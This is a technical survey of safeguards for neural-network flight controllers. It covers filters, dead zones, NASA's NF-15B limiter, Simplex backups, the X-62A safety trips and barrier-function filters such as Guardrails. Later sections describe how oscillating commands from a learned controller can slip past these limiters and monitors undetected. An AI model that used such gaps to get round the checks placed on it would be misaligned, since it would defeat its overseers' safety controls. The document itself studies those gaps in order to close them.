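FlightGlobal reports that the Gripen's later P11 software had completed its initial flight trials and contained 11 such filters for pitch, roll and yaw. The filters act when the control surfaces approach their maximum speed, and remove the delay when the pilot quickly reverses the stick.

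A compensated rate limiter reverses the surface when the command reverses, which can move the surface away from the commanded angle. Suppose a command rises from 0 to 10 degrees in 0.25 seconds, drops to 8 degrees over the next 0.1 seconds and stays there. An ordinary limiter set at 20 degrees per second reaches 8 degrees after 0.4 seconds. A simple compensated limiter with the same setting is at 5 degrees when the command reverses, follows it down to 3 degrees, and doesn't reach 8 degrees until 0.6 seconds.

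*Phase Compensated Rate Limiters for Alleviation of Pilot-Induced Oscillations* (Kendall, 2005) applies the technique to oscillations for which rate-limited ailerons and spoilers appeared to be a main cause. *A Brief Study of Conditionally Enabled Phase Compensated Rate Limiters* (Kendall, 2008) suggests installing the limiters in a new aircraft but leaving them disarmed. If flight tests reveal an unexpected oscillation, the team already has a remedy and avoids a long delay.

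These limiters were designed for pilots, but a network's command may contain a small, fast oscillation on top of a slow movement. A limiter that reacts to every reversal would follow the oscillation instead of the slow movement, so it would probably need a filter in front of it, which would also add lag.

### Low-pass and notch filters

A low-pass filter weakens fast changes and lets slow ones through. For a first-order filter with corner frequency f_c, the share of an oscillation that passes and the lag are

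1 / √(1 + (f/f_c)²) and arctan(f/f_c)

With a corner at 2 Hz, the filter adds 26.6 degrees of lag at 1 Hz. It removes 92% of a tremor at 25 Hz, the fastest that 50 commands a second can produce, but lets through 37% of a tremor at 5 Hz. Lowering the corner to 0.5 Hz would cut that 37% to 10% but raise the lag at 1 Hz to 63 degrees.

The notch filter described earlier achieves the same reduction at 5 Hz with much less lag. The last column of the table gives the gain at which the pitch controller becomes unstable with each filter.

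| Filter | Share passed at 5 Hz | Share passed at 25 Hz | Lag at 1 Hz | Gain limit, per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0 degrees | 15.7 |
| Low-pass, 2 Hz | 37% | 8% | 27 degrees | 11.6 |
| Low-pass, 0.5 Hz | 10% | 2% | 63 degrees | 10.5 |
| Notch at 5 Hz | 10% | 98% | 11 degrees | 13.1 |

With a gain of 13, either low-pass filter makes the loop unstable. Adding the 2 Hz filter to remove a harmless tremor would make the whole aircraft oscillate at about 1.5 Hz. The notch filter leaves the loop barely stable and does not reduce a tremor at 25 Hz.

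Lags from devices in series add up. If the 10-degree command at 1 Hz passes through the 2 Hz filter and then the 20-degree-per-second limiter, the total lag is about 83 degrees. Engineers therefore have to analyse the whole chain, including any filters already in the actuators and sensors. Training the network with the filter in the loop can reduce the problem but does not remove the lag.

### Dead zones

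A dead zone with threshold d outputs zero for inputs between −d and d, and reduces the size of any input outside that range by d. It stops a controller from constantly reacting to sensor noise around zero, which reduces wear on the actuators, and it adds no lag.

A dead zone ignores small commands, but it does not stop a tremor on top of a larger command. If the network holds 5 degrees of elevator with a tremor of 0.3 degrees, a dead zone of 0.5 degrees lets the whole tremor through. A device that ignores small changes instead would stop the tremor, but it would behave like free play in a linkage and add lag.

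A dead zone also weakens the response to small motions. It reduces an oscillation twice the size of the threshold to 39% of its original size. This hardly matters on a stable aircraft, but an unstable one drifts until the error leaves the dead zone and the controller pushes it back. The drift then starts again, which can produce a small limit cycle.

Engineers can also put a dead zone before the learning rule of a network that adapts in flight, so that the network doesn't learn from small errors. NASA used dead zones this way, and they contributed to an oscillation.

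### NASA's NF-15B programme

The NF-15B was a heavily modified F-15 fighter with movable canards (small wings ahead of the main wing). NASA used it from 1999 to test neural networks that could help a pilot control a damaged aircraft. The first network learned the aircraft's aerodynamic characteristics on the ground and supplied them to a conventional controller. Williams reports in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* that the team had trained this network with data for the wrong engine nozzles. The aircraft handled poorly in pitch during the 1999 flights, and the team discovered the mistake only afterwards.

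The team left the error in place as a test for a second, learning network. When that network flew in 2003, the aircraft recorded its output but did not use it for control. The network detected the error, and simulations suggested that its corrections would have improved the handling.

In 2006 a learning network influenced the controls in flight for the first time. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, describe how a conventional controller calculated the pitch, roll and yaw accelerations needed to follow the pilot's commands. Three networks added corrections to these. Each correction was a weighted sum of inputs:

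U = W₁B₁ + W₂B₂ + …

The inputs B included the controller's own commands, the accumulated errors and the angle of attack. The network adjusted each weight W 80 times a second according to the rule

dW/dt = −G(ZB + L|Z|W)

where Z is a measure of the tracking error, G sets the speed of learning and L keeps the weights from growing too far. The network did not come from reinforcement learning and was much simpler than the policies discussed so far. But it too produced flight commands that nobody had written down in advance, and NASA had to protect the aircraft from them.

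One protection was a dead zone on the error. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) explains that the team flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in the simulator with a healthy aircraft and set the thresholds at 120% of the resulting errors, so that the network would learn only when something was wrong. The team also capped the network's weights. For example, a weight capped at 0.5 on the controller's pitch command can change that command by at most half.

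### The floating limiter

The network ran on a single computer without a backup, and the team worried most about a hardover, a command that goes rapidly to an extreme and stays there. The pilots required that disconnecting the network never change the normal load factor by more than 2 g or the lateral load factor by more than 0.5 g.

A fixed limit on load factor could not meet this requirement. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, describes a simulated pitch hardover in which the limit disconnected the network at 6 g, but the aircraft was already rotating so fast that the load factor peaked at about 10.5 g. In a roll hardover, the sideways acceleration never reached the limit, so the network stayed connected.

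The team therefore developed a floating limiter, which places a moving window around the network's command:

1. Inside the window, the command can change as fast as it likes.
2. The window constantly tries to centre itself on the command, but it can only drift slowly.
3. If the command reaches the edge, the limiter holds it there, a timer starts and the network stops learning.
4. If the command stays at the edge too long, or passes a fixed outer limit, the network disconnects and the conventional controller takes over.

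For pitch, the window setting was 52 degrees per second squared and the outer limit was 300. With the left stabilator (half of the movable tailplane) locked at its trim position, the window could eventually drift by 90 degrees per second squared each second, and the timer ran for 0.1 seconds. If the setting is the distance from the centre of the window to its edge, a jump from 0 to 40 passes at once, while a jump to 100 is limited to 52 and the network disconnects after 0.1 seconds. The window can keep up with a command that rises steadily by 80 each second, so that command can reach 300. The network could therefore make a large correction to rebalance a damaged aircraft only if it made the correction slowly.

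The drift was deliberately very slow before a simulated failure, when the network had little to correct. It increased for three seconds after the failure and then changed to its final value.

In the simulated pitch hardover, the floating limiter kept the peak to about 2.3 g. In another simulation, with reduced stability and no limiter, a hardover produced 11 g and more than 200% of design limit load in the forward fuselage. With the limiter, the peak was 2.5 g and the fuselage load stayed well below 80%. The engineers checked the timing by simulating a hardover at every half-second of each manoeuvre, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs.

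Bomben and colleagues found that, in flight, the limiter disconnected the network unnecessarily a few times when the pilots flew aggressively, but not during normal flying. It also kept the pilots from pulling the stick back faster than the window drifted.

The floating limiter does not catch an oscillation that stays inside its window. A command that alternates between plus and minus 40 degrees per second squared at 1 Hz would never reach the edge of the window, but if the aircraft followed it fully, the nose would swing 1 degree either way every second. The limiter was also designed for corrections to a conventional controller. A policy that flies the aircraft by itself has to make large, fast changes in an ordinary pull-up, so a limiter with the same window would probably disconnect it during normal manoeuvres.

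### Why a load-factor limit does not protect every part

Many aircraft limit the load factor automatically. The Gripen, for example, has a system that stops the pilot from exceeding limits on load factor and angle of attack, according to Sweden's accident investigation authority (SHK, 1993). Such a system limits the total lift, but a part can still break because of how the forces are distributed.

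Take two tail surfaces whose centres are 4 metres apart, with upward forces F_L and F_R. The load factor depends on their sum, while the twisting moment on the rear fuselage depends on their difference:

M = 2(F_R − F_L)

If each surface carries 10 kilonewtons upwards, the sum is 20 kilonewtons and the twist is zero. If the right surface carries 40 kilonewtons upwards and the left carries 20 downwards, the sum is still 20, so the load factor need not change. But the twist is 120 kilonewton-metres, and the root of the right surface carries four times its previous load.

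The simulated failures on the NF-15B produced such combinations. The left stabilator froze 4 degrees from its trim position, and the control system rebalanced the aircraft with the other surfaces. The table gives the angles that Bomben and colleagues report.

| Surface | Normal flight | Left stabilator failed |
|---|---|---|
| Left stabilator | 3.3 degrees | −0.7 degrees |
| Right stabilator | 3.4 degrees | 6.4 degrees |
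| Left aileron | 0.1 degrees | 5.9 degrees |
| Right aileron | 0.5 degrees | −5.2 degrees |

The sum of the two stabilator angles falls only from 6.7 to 5.7 degrees, but the difference between them grows from 0.1 to 7.1 degrees, and the ailerons have to counter the resulting roll. This happens in trimmed flight, before the pilot starts a manoeuvre, and a display of load factor would not show it.

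The team had a model that calculated 45 loads on the aircraft's components at 20 places in the structure. It tried to run the model on board as a safety monitor, but the flight control computer did not have enough memory. The team instead used the model before each flight and in the control room, and flew only manoeuvres whose worst predicted load stayed within 70% of design limit load. Larson and colleagues describe a limit of 80% for later flights.

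Bomben and colleagues conclude that the model would not have been reliable enough to use on board. The engineers repeatedly adjusted its limits after comparing predictions with measured loads. If the model had been on board, each adjustment would have required changing and retesting the flight software.

Most measured loads stayed below 70% of limit load, but a few on the ailerons reached 84%. The aileron actuators were too weak to break the ailerons, because a strong enough air load would push the surface back. The stabilator actuators, however, were strong enough to damage the structure. A suitable command limit therefore depends on the individual part as well as on the aircraft.

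With a smaller model, an engineer could limit a few dangerous combinations directly, such as the difference between the stabilators at a given airspeed. This would need less memory than 45 load calculations but protect only against the combinations the engineer had identified.

### Flight results with reduced stability

In one kind of simulated failure, the team made the aircraft less stable by changing how the canards responded to angle of attack. In *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, Bosworth measured how close the control loop came to instability. In the most severe case flown both with and without the network, the loop's gain would have had to drop by 18% to make the aircraft unstable without the network, and by 44% with it. The network also raised the phase margin from 17 to 46 degrees.

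These figures are the strongest result for the network, but they describe the aircraft at one stage of learning. When the pilot repeated a test in which he moved the stick faster and faster, the weights kept changing and the gain rose further. The aircraft followed the desired response more closely, but its margin against fast oscillations shrank. Bosworth warns that a continued rise could eventually excite structural modes. The learning rule responded only to tracking errors, so a shrinking margin could not affect it until an oscillation began. One weight reached its cap during the repeated test, which limited its further effect.

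Bomben and colleagues report that an early version of the conventional controller had a high gain and coped well with failures, but did not suppress structural vibration enough. The team therefore lowered the gain, which made the aircraft harder to control after a failure and meant the network had to contribute much more.

### Roll oscillations with a locked stabilator

The results were worse when the left stabilator froze. A pitch command then produced only half the expected pitching moment and rolled the aircraft. Two pilots flew in close formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is best and 10 is worst. They rated the tendency to oscillate on a separate scale, where 1 means none.

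The table gives the handling rating for fine corrections, followed by the oscillation rating. Pilot B rated pitch and roll separately when the network was on.

| Stabilator position | Pilot | Without the network | With the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trim | A | 3 / 3 | 3 / 4, later 3 |
| Trim | B | 4 / 4 | Pitch 4 / 2, roll 7 / 4 |
| 2 degrees from trim | A | 3 / 2 | 2 / 1 |
| 2 degrees from trim | B | 3 / 2 | Pitch 4 / 2, roll 7 / 5 |
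| 4 degrees from trim | A | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 |
| 4 degrees from trim | B | 3 / 2 | Pitch 4 / 2, roll 4 / 2 |

Pilot B had roll oscillations in two of the three cases, while Pilot A had none. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes put the recorded weights into a model of the aircraft to find out why. The main cause was a weight of 0.33 that fed roll commands into the pitch controls. It reduced the unwanted pitching when the pilot rolled the aircraft, but it also distorted the roll response.

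Another weight, in the roll network, could have corrected this. It stood at −0.15, and in the model a value of −0.5 restored a normal roll response. The dead zone, which was meant to prevent unnecessary learning, prevented this change. Formation flying mostly requires pitch corrections, and the roll errors stayed below the dead zone's threshold even during the oscillation. The thresholds came from a healthy aircraft, on which errors of that size were harmless.

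The network also affected pitch. When the pilots tracked a target in a 3 g turn with the stabilator locked at trim, Pilot B's oscillation rating for pitch rose from 2 without the network to 5 with it. Bomben and colleagues conclude that the network somewhat reduced the mixing of pitch and roll but made the aircraft much more prone to pitch oscillations.

The small number of ratings makes it hard to separate the network's effect from the pilots' own learning. Flying without the network, Pilot A rated fine corrections at 5 on his first flight with the stabilator locked at trim, and rated the same failure at 3 on a later flight. The pilots had begun to move the stick diagonally to cancel the unwanted roll, apparently without noticing.

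### The revised network

Burken, Hanson and colleagues, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, trace much of the trouble to the network's inputs. One input contained the conventional controller's response to the error, and the learning rule multiplied it by a measure of the same error. When the two had the same sign, their product was positive whichever way the aircraft was off target, so the weight tended to grow in one direction.

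Delay made this worse. The network's output took four to five computer cycles, or 50 to 62.5 milliseconds, to reach the flight computer, so some error remained however well the network learned, and the network increased its gain in response. Eventually the aircraft oscillated, which created larger errors and made the weight grow faster. This could continue after the pilot had stopped moving the stick. Caps on the weights and large dead zones had contained this growth, but the dead zones had the side effect seen in the roll oscillations.

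The team removed the problematic input and replaced the separate thresholds for each input with one for each axis. For roll, the network now ignored errors below 2 degrees per second. The weights also decayed slightly at every step, and learning slowed down during abrupt manoeuvres:

G′ = G / (1 + BᵀRB)

Here B is the list of inputs, and R sets how strongly each one slows learning. With a single input of 3 and R equal to 1, the network learns at a tenth of its normal speed.

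In flight, with the stabilator locked at trim, the largest roll-rate error in a series of turns was about 7 degrees per second with the revised network, compared with about 14 without a network and at least as large an error with the original one. The average handling rating for fine corrections in formation was 4 without a network, 5 with the original and 3 with the revised one. Burken and colleagues caution that a definitive rating would require more data. The improvement came from several changes made at once, so the flights do not show how much the smaller dead zone contributed.

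The aircraft retired in January 2009, and Emami and colleagues report that NASA then started a project to develop simpler adaptive controllers that would be easier to verify. Later researchers also addressed the oscillations directly. *Flight Test Evaluation of a Loss of Control Mitigation System* describes a device that counters oscillations by adjusting how strongly the aircraft responds to the stick, and changes the stick force to alert the pilot that it is active. The researchers flight-tested it with an adaptive controller from earlier programmes. Unlike a fixed filter, such a device does not have to weaken the pilot's commands when there is no oscillation.

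## Run-time monitors and backup controllers

Clamps, rate limits and filters act on a command regardless of the aircraft's altitude or direction of flight. A steady 1 g command passes through all of them, whether the aircraft is cruising or descending towards the ground. Even the floating limiter on the NF-15B checked only the command's size and rate of change. In run-time assurance, a separate system measures the aircraft's state in flight and changes or replaces the network's command when that command would take the aircraft past a limit.

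### Switching to a backup controller

The simplest design, called the Simplex architecture, combines a monitor that tracks the aircraft, a backup controller that can fly a simple, trusted manoeuvre, and a rule that determines whether the learned controller or the backup flies.

The rule must trigger before the aircraft breaks a limit. The aircraft in the earlier example descends at 20 degrees and needs about 60 metres to level out with a 4 g pull. At 50 metres above its lowest permitted altitude, it has broken no limit, but a 4 g pull can no longer keep it above that altitude. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) therefore distinguishes the states that satisfy the limits now from the smaller set of states from which the aircraft can keep satisfying them. The monitor has to keep the aircraft in the smaller set.

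Engineers can calculate that set before the flight and store it as a formula. This makes the in-flight check fast, but the calculation is difficult for a system with many state variables, and the stored set is often much smaller than the true one. Alternatively, the monitor can repeatedly simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current state during the flight and check whether it stays within the limits. This works for more complicated aircraft, but the prediction becomes less accurate the further ahead it reaches.

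The switch also needs a margin for reaction time. According to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), designers commonly shrink the recoverable set by the most the state can change in one time step. If the load factor can rise by 10 g per second and disconnecting the network takes 0.1 seconds, a monitor enforcing a 6 g limit must act at 5 g. The fixed limit in the NF-15B simulation had no such margin, and the load factor far exceeded it.

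### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The best-known system of this type protects human pilots. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service on US Air Force F-16s in autumn 2014. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery from its current state, and compares that path with a digital terrain map plus a safety buffer. If the path meets the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls 5 g, then returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the ground.

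In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn of nearly 9 g. His F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and Auto GCAS pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Hobbs and colleagues report that the designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. One pilot had said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and recovered when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the engineers decided that Auto GCAS should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained before a recovery became impossible. In the 20-degree descent, which loses 51 metres a second, the aircraft drops about 77 metres in that time.

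A system that supervises a network could intervene earlier than one that supervises a pilot, who may be annoyed by early interventions. It would still have to meet most of the other requirements. Auto GCAS does not start a recovery when the aircraft is too slow, its angle of attack is too high, or a subsystem it depends on has failed. A network that stalls the aircraft could therefore make this backup unavailable, and a network that oscillates the elevator at 20,000 feet would not trigger it.

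### Safety trips on the X-62A

The X-62A's safety trips cover many more quantities. The Air Current reports that when the aircraft approaches any of more than 200 limits, a trip disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. The trips date from the late 1990s, and the Air Force left them unchanged in 2022 when it upgraded the computers to run machine-learning models. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, said that after a trip things "still look like they're going bad initially, but then they slowly get better".

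In the Have Leash analysis, Hobbs and colleagues give examples of what such trips may monitor: the angles and speeds of the control surfaces, angle of attack, sideslip, airspeed, normal and sideways load factor, and structural limits on the surfaces. Some of these could catch an oscillating command. An elevator that oscillates by 6 degrees at 5 Hz peaks at 188 degrees per second, so a trip set at 60 degrees per second would disconnect the network almost immediately. A 1-degree oscillation at the same frequency peaks at 31 degrees per second and would not trigger the trip. On the invented aircraft with a 5 Hz wing mode, this smaller oscillation would eventually produce a quarter of limit load, hundreds of times a minute.

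Gray said that none of the AI test points carried more risk than normal F-16 flying. That is good evidence for the arrangement as a whole, which includes a safety pilot. An uncrewed aircraft would need a backup controller that can do everything the safety pilot does after the monitor trips.

### Latched and unlatched switching

The design must specify when the backup gives control back. An unlatched design returns control as soon as the condition that triggered the monitor ends. A latched design waits for a separate release condition, such as a fixed time, a particular flight condition or a decision by a person. The safety trips are latched, since the pilot keeps control until the crew re-engages the experiment. Auto GCAS is latched only until the aircraft is on a path that clears the terrain.

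An unlatched switch between two steady commands can create an oscillation. Suppose a network keeps commanding 0 g near an altitude floor, and the backup commands 2 g. The monitor selects the backup whenever the current rate of descent would take the aircraft below the floor within two seconds, and the network otherwise. Each switch takes effect 0.1 seconds late, and the load factor follows its command with the 0.25-second time constant used earlier.

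Once the aircraft has levelled out near the floor, the switch keeps alternating between the two controllers. The load factor swings between about 0.2 and 1.8 g every 1.2 seconds. The altitude changes by less than 30 centimetres either way, so the test would look successful on a plot of altitude, even though the crew would have a very rough ride. Engineers call this rapid switching chatter. Hobbs and colleagues warn that it can wear out actuators and disturb onboard equipment.

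Switching can even make a stable system unstable. *Safe Linear-Quadratic Dual Control with Almost Sure Performance Guarantee* (2021) gives an example with two modes, described by the matrices

A₀ = [0.5 2; 0 0.5] and A₁ = [0.5 0; 2 0.5]

where a semicolon separates the rows. At each step, the current mode's matrix multiplies the state. Under either mode alone, the state eventually shrinks by about half per step. If the modes alternate at every step, it grows by a factor of about 4.5 every two steps. Each mode causes a temporary increase before it settles, and the switch always comes during the increase. If the first mode lasts six steps each time and the second lasts one, the state shrinks again.

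The dwell time is the minimum time a controller must stay in charge. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses it to decide when a ground robot may return to its high-performance controller. A variant, the average dwell time, permits a few quick switches if they are rare enough overall.

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) uses the safety margin instead of a clock. Its main condition for returning control to a neural controller is

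h ≥ mη |dh/dt|

where h is the margin, η the length of a time step and m the number of steps for which the neural controller should be able to keep control. If the margin is changing by 20 metres a second and the designer wants at least two seconds without another switch, the margin has to be 40 metres. The condition does not guarantee those two seconds, because the rate can change. A stricter version would, but it might leave the backup in control for longer than necessary.

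A long dwell time can also prolong the interruption needlessly, because the backup may be able to level the aircraft but not complete the mission. If the learned controller has just oscillated, however, returning to it quickly makes little sense, because the conditions that caused the oscillation are probably still there.

### Control barrier functions

A safety filter avoids the abrupt switch by changing the command only as much as necessary. One way to build such a filter uses a control barrier function, h(x), which is positive when the state x is safe and zero at the limit. The safe set is

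h(x) ≥ 0

For an altitude floor, h is the height above the floor. The filter must stop h from falling below zero, but forbidding any decrease would prevent the aircraft from ever descending. It instead limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

Here γ is a positive constant. With γ = 0.5 per second, an aircraft 200 metres above the floor may descend at up to 100 metres per second, and an aircraft 20 metres above it may descend at up to 10 metres per second. If the condition always holds, h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−γt), which never reaches zero.

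At each moment the filter solves a small optimisation problem. Given the network's desired command u_d, it chooses the command u that

minimises ‖u − u_d‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh

where dh/dt depends on u. If the network's command already satisfies the condition, the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise it selects the nearest command that does. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* shows that with a single condition the answer is an explicit formula, so the flight computer needs no iterative solver.

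### An altitude floor with numbers

The altitude floor has a complication. The rate of change of the height h is the vertical speed v, and a load-factor command does not change v instantly. The condition on dh/dt therefore contains no command for the filter to choose. The remedy is to apply the same kind of condition a second time, to the extended function

h_e = v + γh

With the wings level and a shallow flight path, the vertical acceleration is g(N − 1), where N is the load factor and g the acceleration of gravity. If we ignore the delay between command and load factor, the condition dh_e/dt ≥ −γh_e becomes

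N ≥ 1 − (2γv + γ²h)/g

Suppose the aircraft is descending at 20 metres a second, so v = −20, and γ is 0.5 per second. The network commands 1 g, which would continue the descent. The table shows the filter's output at different heights if the aircraft is still descending at that rate.

| Height above the floor | Lowest permitted command | Output of the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | −2.1 g | 1.0 g, unchanged |
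| 100 m | 0.5 g | 1.0 g, unchanged |
| 80 m | 1.0 g | 1.0 g, unchanged |
| 60 m | 1.5 g | 1.5 g |
| 40 m | 2.0 g | 2.0 g |

In an actual descent, the filter starts to intervene at 80 metres and slows the aircraft early, so the last two rows never apply. The load factor peaks at just under 1.4 g two seconds later, when the aircraft is 44 metres above the floor. After ten seconds, the aircraft is 1.9 metres above the floor and sinking at less than a metre a second.

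A larger γ lets the network fly closer to the floor before the filter intervenes, but requires a harder correction. With γ = 2, the filter does not intervene until the aircraft is 20 metres above the floor, and the load factor peaks at 2.5 g. In the steeper descent of 51 metres a second, that setting would require nearly 5 g. The derivation contains no upper limit on the command, so the filter would command that load even if the aircraft were cleared for only 4 g. If a clamp then cut the command to 4 g, the proof that the aircraft stays above the floor would no longer hold.

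The filter is also a feedback controller, with its own gain. If the load factor follows its command with a time constant τ, the height obeys the following equation while the filter is in control:

τh‴ + h″ + 2γh′ + γ²h = 0

where primes mark rates of change. This is stable only if γ is below 2/τ, or 8 per second for a time constant of 0.25 seconds. Above that, the filter and the aircraft would oscillate together, although the proof for the simpler model without the lag is correct for any γ.

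Researchers disagree about whether such filters chatter. Hobbs and colleagues write that the filters eliminate chatter, because the output changes smoothly with the state and the desired command. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, who work on ground robots, list chatter as one of the method's main weaknesses, because small fluctuations near the limit can turn the correction on and off. Both can be right, depending on γ. In the altitude example with γ = 0.5, a 1-metre error in the measured height changes the lowest permitted command by less than 0.03 g. With γ = 5, the same error changes it by 2.5 g, so a noisy altimeter would shake the aircraft.

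### A filter over a neural controller in simulation

*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* tests filters that keep an aircraft away from other aircraft and from geofences, which are boundaries it must not cross. The first version's barrier function included position and velocity but not bank angle, so the filter could change the throttle and pitch but never rolled the aircraft. At a vertical geofence, the filter commanded the aircraft to slow to a complete stop. This satisfied the filter's mathematical condition but would have made a real aeroplane fall. A second version included the turning rate, and the simulated aircraft turned away from the geofence.

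The second version then supervised a neural network on a more detailed model of the X-62A, which engineers had built from flight-test data and which included time delays. The network was trained with reinforcement learning to fly level at a given altitude, heading and speed. When another aircraft approached on a collision course, the filter changed the network's throttle, roll-rate and load-factor commands, and the two aircraft stayed apart. The filter's own model was much simpler than the simulator's and left out angle of attack and sideslip, so the result suggests that a simple model can be good enough.

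It was a single scenario, however, in which the network's task was to fly straight and level, and nobody tried to make it oscillate. The simulator also monitored limits on load factor, angle of attack and the position and speed of the control surfaces, and stopped if the aircraft exceeded one. The filter's proof did not cover these limits. The researchers tuned the filter until the simulation ran without violating them, but the filter might not keep the aircraft within them in another encounter.

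Combining several limits in one function also costs space. The paper uses

h = −(1/κ) ln(Σ e^(−κhᵢ))

where each hᵢ is the margin to one limit and κ sets how closely h follows the smallest of them. The result never overstates the smallest margin, but it can understate it by up to (ln n)/κ for n limits. With the paper's value of κ = 0.007 and three limits, that is 157 metres. For fast aircraft in open airspace this hardly matters, but in close formation it would be far too much.

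### How Guardrails blends two commands

Singletary and colleagues flight-tested a filter of this type on the X-62A in September 2024 and published the results in March 2026. Their system, Guardrails, combines a predicted backup manoeuvre with a gradual transfer of control. The backup is a level 180-degree turn, which takes the aircraft away from a geofence without approaching an altitude limit.

While it supervises the pilot, Guardrails continuously repeats the same steps:

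1. It simulates the backup turn from the aircraft's current state.
2. It finds the smallest margin to any limit along the predicted path, and checks that the turn ends in a safe condition. The lower of the two results is h.
3. It calculates a weight λ = exp(−β max(0, h)), where β sets how early the backup starts to take part.
4. It sends the aircraft the blended command u = (1 − λ)u_desired + λu_backup.

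For illustration, suppose β is 0.01 per foot. With a margin of 500 feet, λ is below 0.01 and the pilot has almost full control. At 100 feet, λ is 0.37. If the pilot then commands 0.2 g to push the nose down and the backup commands 1.2 g, the aircraft receives about 0.57 g. When the margin is zero, λ is 1 and the aircraft receives only the backup's command.

An optimising filter of this kind would have to calculate how h changes with each of the aircraft's state variables, which becomes slow for a complicated model. Blending avoids that calculation, but Jäger and colleagues point out that two conflicting commands can cancel. If the pilot commands a left roll at 30 degrees per second and the backup commands a right roll at the same rate, a λ of 0.5 produces no roll, and the aircraft keeps its bank angle while the margin shrinks. The backup's command outweighs the pilot's only once λ has risen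 further.

### The Guardrails flights

Guardrails flew on five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024 and completed all 14 test points. A human pilot gave the desired commands at every test point, and at many of them deliberately tried to break the limits. The method is also meant for AI agents, but these flights do not show how it handles a learned controller.

For load factor, the team used the clamp from 0.2 to 4 g instead of the predicted turn. There were overshoots of a fraction of a g in flight, which Singletary and colleagues suggest preventing with a lower clamp or a better model of the actuators.

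In the altitude test, the floor was 18,700 feet and the ceiling was 22,700. The pilot started just under 21,000 feet, pushed against the ceiling and then the floor, and crossed neither. The weight λ stayed below 1 throughout, so the pilot always kept some control, and λ fell quickly when he turned away from a limit. In other tests he flew towards a geofence, sometimes while also descending towards an altitude floor. He rolled towards the fence while Guardrails held the aircraft parallel to it.

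The aircraft also oscillated in the altitude test, bouncing gently up and down for part of the time between 250 and 300 seconds as the pilot kept pushing near a limit. The changes in λ caused this. When the aircraft got closer to the limit, the backup gained influence and pushed it away, which returned influence to the pilot, who pushed it back. A steeper rise in λ would reduce the bouncing, but the team decided against it because it would take more control from the pilot. That reason would largely disappear if a network replaced the pilot. But a network might respond to each change in λ faster than a pilot does, so engineers would have to test the combination again.

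The team counts all 14 test points as successes, which is fair if small overshoots of the load-factor limit are acceptable. Even if the test points were independent, 14 successes would only show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 19%. The results are more persuasive than this bound alone would be, because the pilot was trying to cause a failure.

A filter may since have flown with an AI agent. The Air Force Test Center says that the HAVE HOLIDAYS programme, flown on the X-62A in April 2026, included an agent from an outside developer and "enhanced safety rules" that stop autonomous vehicles from violating limits set by the user. The announcement does not describe the rules, report results or say whether the rules ever had to correct the agent.

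### Oscillations inside the limits

Designers want a filter to leave the network's commands unchanged when the aircraft is far from any limit, but this also lets oscillating commands through, which is a serious weakness. In level flight 500 metres above the floor, the altitude filter with γ = 0.5 permits any command above −11.7 g. If a network alternated between 1 and 3 g five times a second, both this filter and the 0.2–4 g clamp would pass every command unchanged.

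Guardrails would respond in the same way. Its prediction starts from the current state and assumes that the backup flies from then on, so it does not include the network's next reversal. The model also treats the aircraft as a point mass, so it cannot represent wing vibration. Closer to a limit, the blend multiplies the network's oscillation by 1 − λ, but only because the aircraft happens to be near a boundary.

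The proof behind a filter covers only the quantities that its designers put into h. They can add structural loads if they have a formula for them. Take the rudder example from earlier, in which the force on the fin is roughly proportional to u − x, where u is the rudder deflection and x the sideslip. A designer could set

h = 2 − |u − x|

to keep the force below twice that of the first full deflection. At the end of the first swing the sideslip is 1.7. A full reversal to −1 would produce a force of 2.7, so the filter would stop the rudder at −0.3. A fixed clamp cannot do this, because a rudder deflection of −1 is harmless when the sideslip is zero.

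Wing vibration is harder to include. The filter would need sensors on the wing to measure the vibration's current size and phase, and a model accurate enough to predict how each elevator movement would affect it. A separate detector for oscillation in the commands is simpler.

### What an oscillation detector would need

The Airbus detectors for oscillatory failure cases would miss an oscillation that the network commands, so a detector for a learned controller has to check the command. If the network commands load factor or pitch rate, the detector should also check the elevator command that the lower layers calculate from it, because the elevator command moves the surface.

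One simple method compares the last n commands uₖ, issued at times tₖ, with a sine and a cosine wave at the frequency f of a structural mode:

A = (2/n) √[(Σ uₖ cos 2πftₖ)² + (Σ uₖ sin 2πftₖ)²]

If the command contains a steady oscillation at that frequency, A is its amplitude. At 50 commands a second, a window of 20 commands covers 0.4 seconds, or two full cycles of a 5 Hz mode.

Ordinary manoeuvres can cause false alarms. A single abrupt elevator step of 10 degrees produces a reading, A, of up to 3.2 degrees, although nothing is oscillating. The reading disappears after 0.4 seconds, when the step leaves the window, so a detector that raises an alarm only when A stays above 2 degrees for 0.45 seconds would ignore the step.

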